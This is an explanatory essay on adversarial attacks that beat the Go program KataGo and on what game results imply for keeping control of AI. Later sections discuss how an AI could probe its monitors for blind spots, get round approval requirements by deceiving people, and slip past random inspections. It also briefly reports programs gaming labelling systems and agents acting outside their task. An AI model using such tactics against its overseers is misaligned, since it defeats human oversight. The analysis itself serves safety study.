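People could still use the attacks, with varying difficulty. Pelrine reproduced the gift attack when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the cyclic attack at 512 visits. In the winning game, the last threat to the ring was also a valuable capture elsewhere, which may have diverted KataGo's search from the danger. The larger ring was easier, and Pelrine beat the December network with it on the third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

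### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand repairs known weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process by training a defender and an adversary in turn, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved defender.

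In each round, the defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits, and it also beat the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go very badly.

The final defender lost 59% of its games to the last adversary when using 4,096 visits and 42% when using 65,536. No defender had trained against it. The earlier adversaries had all used rings too, with changes such as a larger group inside the ring or a different location. Each version was a new problem for the network, although a person who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all.

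Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the final defender without using any of the intermediate adversaries. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary and had to discover rings on its own. Trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, it won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits.

This adversary induces the defender to build a ring held together by *bamboo joints*, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut a joint. The defender connects it and fills the ring's last empty point, so the adversary captures everything. A human could avoid this by capturing one of the many adversary stones that are one move from capture.

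More search stopped this attack almost completely. When the final defender used 4,096 visits, the adversary won only 4% of games, and its training had levelled off. Another new adversary, fine-tuned from the original, won 91% of games against 512 visits and 5% against 4,096. More search did not protect the defender from every adversary, however. The last adversary from the nine rounds beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although that adversary had trained only against defenders using up to 512 visits.

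### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo and most other Go programs used *convolutional* networks, in which each layer passes information between nearby points. Such a network needs many layers to connect the far sides of a large ring. A *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, lets all parts of the board exchange information in every layer. A transformer might avoid the mistake if it was caused by the difficulty of passing information around the ring.

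Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play, using about 3% of the computation needed for the 2022 version of KataGo. They estimate it reaches the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits per move and becomes superhuman with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. Ryan Li won the other with the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo also misplayed until its developer added positions from it to self-play.

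The transformer still misevaluates rings. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training. A fine-tuned version of the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine beat the transformer at about the same level of search.

A position on an 11×11 board shows the mistake. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gives White a 79.9% chance of winning. Changing one stone breaks the ring, and the estimate for White drops to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluates the original position correctly.

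A mixture of the two designs may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested one on games played by the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. The test used known ring positions, so it shows little about how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

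### What the defences achieved

The table gives the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search by the victim. A dash means Tseng and colleagues give no exact figure in their main results. The last column gives all the computation used to train the adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the victim. The original attack's share is 10% here, lower than Wang and colleagues' 14%, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took more computation.

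| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Seeded, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| Seeded, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Seeded, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
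| After nine rounds | Last of the nine | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New, from early version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | New, from original | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat when it searches heavily. The undefended network lost 72% of its games even with ten million visits, while the defended convolutional networks lost a smaller share with only 65,536 visits.

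Attacks also came to require more compute. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, compared with 3,671 for the one that beat the May 2024 network and 7,337 for the last of the nine, including the training of any networks they started from. But KataGo's training compute had nearly doubled by May 2024, so the attack on that network used a slightly smaller fraction of KataGo's compute than the original attack had. Whether the repair improved training-compute robustness therefore depends on whether we compare the attacker's compute with its earlier level or with the defender's compute.

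The transformer is an exception, because training its adversary took more computation than training the transformer itself. Most of that computation went into the original adversary, and the fine-tuning alone used about 73% as much as training the transformer. Changing the network therefore did not remove the weakness, but this result does not establish that transformers can be attacked with little computation.

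None of the defended programs meets the human standard. In the main cyclic attacks, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it in time, and could avoid the gift attack by not offering the gift. The programs also fail the search standard against the strongest adversaries, because they need more search to beat them than to beat copies of themselves. They do much better by this standard against the gift and bamboo-joint adversaries.

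### Why self-play might leave the weakness

Self-play gives KataGo few rings to learn from. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer adds that ring positions vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, whether the group inside can survive and how many empty points each group has. Self-play explores ordinary races to capture stones well enough, but what the network learns from them does not carry over reliably to rings. An adversary needs to exploit only one or two of the resulting mistakes, and once it wins regularly, it gains little by finding more.

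Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is to blame, which would explain why rings stay rare. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it does so for both. Neither side then has a reason to use more than 100 moves to surround the ring, so neither loses a game because of the mistake.

The transformer experiment gives this explanation some support. The transformer made the mistake too, so convolutional layers are not necessary for it. But both networks share KataGo's input features, output layers and search method as well as training by self-play, so the experiment does not establish that self-play is the cause. A much deeper transformer might do better, though the error on an 11×11 board makes lack of depth a less convincing explanation.

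The transformer and a convolutional network trained the same way for comparison both became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as they grew stronger. This suggests that self-play may teach a shortcut for judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails on rings, rather than just leaving an old mistake uncorrected.

The seeded games and the nine rounds gave the networks many examples of rings, so a shortage of examples does not fully explain the failures. The networks learned to handle those rings and then failed on slightly different ones, while an amateur can learn the general idea from a short explanation. A better way to test self-play's role would be to train the same network against more varied opponents and then attack it.

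### Training against other opponents

In 2019, DeepMind trained the main players of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a *league* that also contained frozen earlier versions and *exploiters*, programs trained to find weaknesses in the others. The exploiters exposed mistakes that the main players could then learn to avoid, much as the adversaries did in the nine rounds against KataGo. They did not need to be good all-round players to do this.

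A related method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), chooses opponents more systematically. It keeps a collection of strategies, finds an equilibrium among them and adds a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with only rock, the method adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is always to play paper, so it adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy can beat that on average.

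In Go, each repair takes a lot of computation and may be incomplete. The nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days to train, about 18 times as many as the nine defenders, and the defenders still had weaknesses that a new adversary could find. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a program fails, without training an adversary.

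Other training methods are designed to approach an equilibrium. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, which researchers have used to beat professional poker players, tracks how much better each alternative action would have done (its regret) and chooses actions with greater accumulated regret more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the player's average strategy approaches an equilibrium. DeepNash uses a different method to approximate an equilibrium in Stratego, which has far more possible games than Go.

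Tseng and colleagues think that PSRO or DeepNash's method might discover cyclic attacks and teach a Go program to resist them. But an approximate equilibrium can still have weaknesses, as DeepNash's losses to top Stratego players suggest. A Go program trained with DeepNash's method would therefore need to be tested against a newly trained adversary.

A program could also keep learning while opponents search for an exploit. But it might develop new weaknesses as it changed, so its developers would have to keep testing it.

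### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest version of KataGo with a clear published result against a newly trained adversary. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because their software would have needed changes. Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on a network from 2025 or 2026.

KataGo has since adopted transformers too. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but it does not mention rings. The earlier transformer's losses suggest that the new design may not solve the problem. But that transformer was trained without seeded ring positions, so a stronger one trained with them might do better.

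Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 does not show whether the weakness remains, because he won his two games by ordinary play with a head start. Finding out would require training another adversary, and its training games would probably take more compute than those of 2024 because the networks are larger.

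## Judging what a game result implies outside the game

The argument in the opening section has two premises about games and a conclusion about control. Premise 1 is that AI already out-plans the best humans in games. This is true of chess, Go and Stratego, but nobody has shown it for Diplomacy with negotiation. Cicero did well at that game, but one regular player in its league had a higher average score. Premise 2 is that a better planner wins by moves its opponents do not foresee, which is true of only some wins. For example, KataGo won its first game against Shin Jin-seo mostly by making small gains and surviving a risky attack.

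Even if both premises were true without exception, the conclusion would need three further claims:

- Somebody builds an AI that plans better than people at tasks outside games.
- The AI pursues goals that conflict with what people want.
- Its better planning outweighs the advantages people have, such as more resources and AI tools of their own.

Game results are useful evidence about planning but almost no evidence about which goals an AI would have. Russell instead bases his worry about conflicting goals on the difficulty of specifying objectives correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish only to show that people can be confident of losing to a better planner without knowing how they will lose. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, goes much further and concludes that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments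 halt development of the technology. That forecast relies on assumptions about goals that game results cannot test.

### What games give a program that the world may not

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). Players of chess and Go, for example, can always see the whole position. The table lists this and other features that make games easier for a program to learn, and shows whether the results in Stratego and Diplomacy weaken the objection that games are unusual.

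| What games provide | Why it helps a program | Do Stratego and Diplomacy weaken the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Open information | Search can start from the true position | Yes. Ataraxos beat Niemeijer without seeing his pieces' ranks |
| Two sides with opposite interests | Self-play tends towards a strategy that is hard to beat | Partly. Cicero outscored most people in a seven-player league |
| Fixed rules and legal moves | The program knows every available action | Slightly. Cicero wrote free text, but chose its orders from a fixed set |
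| A fast simulator | Practice is quick and cheap | No. Both programs trained in one |
| A clear score | The program can tell which games went well | No. Both games have exact scores |
| Millions of practice games | The program can learn from its mistakes | No. Both programs relied on huge numbers of games |

Sokota and colleagues provide strong evidence against the objection about open information. Earlier methods for handling hidden information needed more computation as the number of possibilities grew. They worked in Texas hold'em poker, where a player can hold 1,326 different hands, but not in Stratego, which has far too many possibilities to track. Their system, Ataraxos, could handle Stratego after training that cost a few thousand dollars.

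The same methods set records in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They also beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. But Ataraxos trained in a simulator that ran millions of updates per second, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

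Barak and Edelman explain that this limit matters because a program rewarded only after a long series of actions learns nothing from attempts that reach a dead end. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the program gets through 100 actions in 37% of attempts, but through 1,000 in only about one in 23,000. In a game, the program can return to an earlier position and try something else, but a company cannot replay last year with different prices.

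However, an AI does not have to learn everything by acting in the world. Barak and Edelman themselves expect powerful systems to come from training on short tasks, such as predicting the next word of a text. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while future AI systems will probably train on a trillion. A worker would need about 500,000 years to take in that many, although their essay says five million. Reading about wars or businesses could replace some of the practice that a game program needs, though it is different from running one.

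Reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that produced most of these game programs, has also worked outside games. Dharna and colleagues list controlling plasma in fusion reactors, managing data centres and designing computer chips. Engineers can measure success in all of these tasks. When they cannot measure it, the program may learn the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns rewards for reducing visible clutter and could therefore hide things in the wrong cupboards.

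The lack of fixed rules can also help an AI. A chess program will not knock over the board, as Yudkowsky points out, but an AI outside a game may be able to take actions that nobody thought to forbid. Dharna and colleagues collect several cases of programs breaking limits their developers had intended to impose. In 2026 tests, some AI agents acted outside the bounds of their task.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

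Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many skills, including hacking and software engineering. They doubt AI will have a large advantage in long-range strategy, because uncertainty grows as a planner looks further ahead. Complex weather models are much better than simple rules over a few days, but their advantage disappears in longer forecasts.

A simple calculation shows how this could limit a planner. Suppose a plan works only if every step goes as expected. One planner is right about each step 95% of the time, and the other is right 90%.

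| Steps in the plan | Better planner succeeds | Other planner succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 24 points |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.003% | less than 1 point |

The difference between the two planners' success rates is largest for plans of moderate length. With 100 steps, both planners almost always fail, but the better one is still about 200 times as likely to succeed. That would matter if it could try many plans with few resources and little time.

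Planners can also change their plans as events unfold. Cicero chose its orders one turn at a time and still did well against people, so a strategic advantage doesn't require a detailed long-range plan.

A commenter on *AI will change the world but won't take it over by playing*, the LessWrong forum's copy of Barak and Edelman's essay, makes the related point that if elaborate plans are a poor use of an AI's abilities, it would choose simple ones that suit its strengths, such as breaking into computer networks. This reply is hard to dismiss because the essay itself predicts that AI will be excellent at hacking.

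Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, argues that the essay misapplies chaos theory. Small errors eventually make a system unpredictable if it keeps moving within fixed limits, as the weather does. But resources and technology can keep growing for a very long time. Barak replied that the predictable part of such growth follows simple trends, which a simple method can forecast about as well as a complex one. He may be right about forecasting, but an AI that acquired money or computing power would keep those gains even if it couldn't predict the next decade.

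Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored about 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

The data are weaker evidence than they seem. One commenter notes that success as an executive may also depend on luck, charisma or emotional intelligence, which would lower leaders' average test score even if intelligence always helped. The scores also cover only the human range. Comparing club chess players with slightly cleverer ones would not have shown how well Stockfish would play.

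### People with AI tools of their own

Lee Sedol had to play alone, but people facing a hostile AI could use other AI systems. Barak and Edelman compare a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to one that AI runs entirely. They think most of AI's value will come from systems with short-term goals, which produce work that people can judge on its own merits. An AI pursuing its own goals over many years would therefore have to beat people who had those systems' help. Winning a game of chess is a short-term goal by their definition, so AlphaZero is not the kind of long-range planner they are sceptical about.

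Barak and Edelman note that people working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. But someone who copied every move from a top program should do as well as the program. AI help could therefore protect a person who contributes no skill, as long as the AI serves that person's interests.

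That last condition is a serious problem if people need help because they cannot trust AI. One commenter asks how easily a "human with AI advisor" turns into an "AI with a human peripheral". Another thinks people with AI advisors would have an advantage over an AI acting alone, because others would be more willing to trust them. Such trust matters in Diplomacy, where players need allies to win, but a program that deceives well can also gain it.

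Barak and Edelman suggested using AI to make computer systems more secure, including by proving mathematically that software behaves as specified. Kosoy doubted that people could define a goal such as "prevent hacking" precisely enough. Barak answered that experts already catalogue and score security weaknesses, and that anyone can check whether an attack works. This check is more useful for attack than for defence, because a system can withstand many attacks and still be unsafe, as KataGo's developer found. A mathematical proof can rule out some attacks, but only those that its assumptions cover.

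### How much room there is above human skill

It is possible to play chess far better than the best people do. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating ever, 2882, while the best programs have ratings above 3600. If these ratings are on the same scale, Carlsen would score less than 2% of the points against those programs. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* asks whether the chess program Stockfish would win so easily because computers are very good at chess or because people are bad at it. If people are bad at chess, the gap may be a poor guide to how far AI could surpass them at tasks that suit them better.

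The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. Their thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". In slides about the essay, Narayanan separates three kinds of limit on human ability: limits of computation in chess, intrinsic limits in writing, and limits of knowledge in medical research. A faster thinker plays better chess, but a medical researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for patients to respond to a treatment.

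*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A law that requires a person's approval is one example. Such limits are only as strong as the people and institutions that enforce them, and an AI that can persuade or deceive the person giving approval may get around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor made their claim testable by predicting that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that evidence has already contradicted some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. It also suggests that their argument may prove as mistaken as earlier doubts about chess programs.

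*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* takes a position between the two, expecting further gains of ordinary size but no miracles. One of its examples is predicting how much a film will earn. Whether it is a small independent film or a Disney blockbuster already explains much of the difference in earnings, so even an excellent forecaster can improve only modestly on a guess based on that.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares two AI forecasting services with a human forecaster who has an outstanding record. On one long-range question, the services gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and the human gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one reads the question. One of the AI forecasts cost $8 and took five minutes. This is good evidence that AI can produce a sensible forecast cheaply, but we can't tell which forecaster is best from similar answers to one question, especially before anyone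 knows the outcome.

Even a small advantage can be decisive if a contest consists of many separate decisions. A player with a 55% chance of winning each bet will lose a single bet 45% of the time, but will win more than half of 1,000 independent bets over 99.9% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more reassuring about one large decision than about thousands of small ones that an AI makes using few resources.

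### General-purpose models that play games

AlphaGo could only play Go, so its success may have had nothing to do with general planning. There is less reason for that doubt when the same language model can play several games. Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle run the Game Arena, where language models compete at chess and, since 2026, at poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, players talk to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf.

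The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all three games. The same models led in tests of calculation, conversation and handling risk, which suggests that some of their skill is general. But the rankings compare language models only with each other, so they don't show whether any of them could beat a human champion or a specialised program such as Stockfish.

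The language models that played Diplomacy had no special training for it either. Playing a game therefore no longer requires a program built for it, though superhuman play may still require one.

General models also have unexpected weaknesses. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes AI systems that excel at some problems and fail at others that look similar. It quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". KataGo's mistake about rings is a similar weakness in a specialised program. The important question for control is whether people could use such a weakness when they needed to.

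### Whether blind spots would help people keep control

The researchers who beat KataGo worked under unusually good conditions. People trying to control a more general AI might have some of the same advantages.

| Advantage against KataGo | Would people have it against a more general AI? |
|---|---|
| A frozen copy to attack | The developer probably would. Other people would need a public or leaked copy |
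| Unlimited queries | The developer would, but the AI might behave differently when it recognises a test |
| About a million practice games | Only in a simulation, which may leave out what matters in a real conflict |
| Compute worth up to 14% of KataGo's training | A developer that could afford to train the AI could probably afford this |
| An exact result for every game | Rarely. People may disagree about whether an attack has worked |

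The developer is therefore in a much better position than anyone else. But it has a strong reason to repair any weakness it finds, because criminals or a rival could exploit the same weakness. A developer that left a weakness in place as a safeguard would have to keep it secret from everyone else, and perhaps from the AI.

KataGo played the same way whether or not its opponent was an adversary, and it could not learn from a loss. A more capable AI might notice that it keeps failing in one kind of situation and avoid that situation. If it could retrain itself, or persuade someone to retrain it, the weakness might disappear after being exploited once. Retraining can fail, though, since new adversaries beat the repaired versions of KataGo. But those adversaries needed more training, and people in a real conflict might not have time for it.

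To be useful to people, a weakness also has to make the AI fail at something it needs to do. Capturing a ring of stones wins at Go because the rules count captured stones and territory. But knowing that an AI misreads a certain kind of picture may not help anyone stop it from copying itself to another computer. Blind spots are most useful if people have also tested the failure under realistic conditions beforehand.

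### Blind spots in people and monitoring systems

An AI could also search for weaknesses in the people and programs that supervise it. If a monitoring program never changes and the AI can see its verdicts, the AI is in the same position as the adversary that attacked KataGo. It can try many small variations and keep the ones the monitor accepts.

This could happen even if the AI has no plan to escape control. If developers reward an AI whenever the monitor reports no problem, training favours both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the monitor misses. Dharna and colleagues mention language models that manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better, and algorithms that got around human supervision in tasks involving physical objects.

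Programs can learn what many people have in common. The versions of Leela tuned to beat people after starting a piece down did this, even though nobody can play a million games against one person while keeping that person from changing. People are also poor at spotting lies, at least in Diplomacy.

Barak and Edelman are more doubtful about manipulation. They point out that an adult's greater intelligence helps only a little in getting a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. A commenter on their essay replies that people are still better at this than another dog, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Both observations fit a moderate advantage. The comparison with dogs may also underestimate persuasion, since an AI can give people arguments, false evidence or a promise of money, none of which would mean much to a dog.

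Supervisors can make themselves harder to exploit by acting at random, as poker players do. Suppose people inspect a random 5% of an AI's actions and recognise every forbidden action they inspect. An AI that needs 50 forbidden actions would escape notice about 8% of the time. If the inspectors recognise only half of the forbidden actions they inspect, it would escape notice 28% of the time. But an AI that needs only one forbidden action would escape notice at least 95% of the time, so random checks cannot replace limits on what the AI can do.

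Supervisors can also prevent the AI from accessing their monitoring program, use several different programs and change them regularly. These measures deny the AI the unchanging copy and unlimited queries that made the attack on KataGo possible. They help least when the programs share a weakness, as several Go programs did.

### A worked judgement

Take the claim that a better planner would beat us as AlphaGo beat Lee. Each test from the opening section bears on it.

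1. **Superiority.** AlphaGo's 4–1 score is weak evidence by itself, but later Go programs clearly surpassed all human players. The claim therefore starts from a sound example. For any other task, somebody would have to show that the AI reliably does better than the best people at that task.
2. **Head start.** Lee and AlphaGo started even. Shin later won two games out of three against a stronger program with a two-stone handicap, so a large enough advantage can make up for weaker play. People may have such an advantage over an AI, but no one has worked out how large it would need to be.
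3. **Foreseeing moves.** Lee did not expect Move 37, but AlphaGo was just as unprepared for his Move 78. Surprise does not always favour the better planner, though being able to predict a loss does not prevent it.
4. **Source of the win.** At least one commentator blamed Lee's defeat in game 2 on mistakes he made when short of time. In a real dispute, people may be able to pause and think. They will lose that option if the AI can act faster than they can respond.
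5. **Deception.** AlphaGo had no way to lie to Lee. A general AI could, so the comparison leaves out an advantage that a weaker planner could also use.
6. **A trained opponent.** Lee had less than a week to look for a weakness. Researchers with a copy of KataGo found one that makes it lose to moves an amateur can learn. A developer might find something similar in its own AI, but only by looking before it needs the answer.
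7. **Repair.** New adversaries beat the repaired versions of KataGo, so weaknesses can last. That helps people who know about the weakness, and also an AI that has found one in its monitors.
8. **Life outside the game.** Go has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an exact score. An AI would have something close to these for finding flaws in software, but not for winning an election or running a country.

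The match with Lee does not justify the claim as it stands, because the match was an even contest between one person and one program under rules that neither could break. A narrower claim is more reasonable. An AI that reliably out-plans people at a particular task would probably beat them at it from an even start, and people hoping to win through a head start or a hidden weakness in the AI would need to have tested that advantage beforehand.
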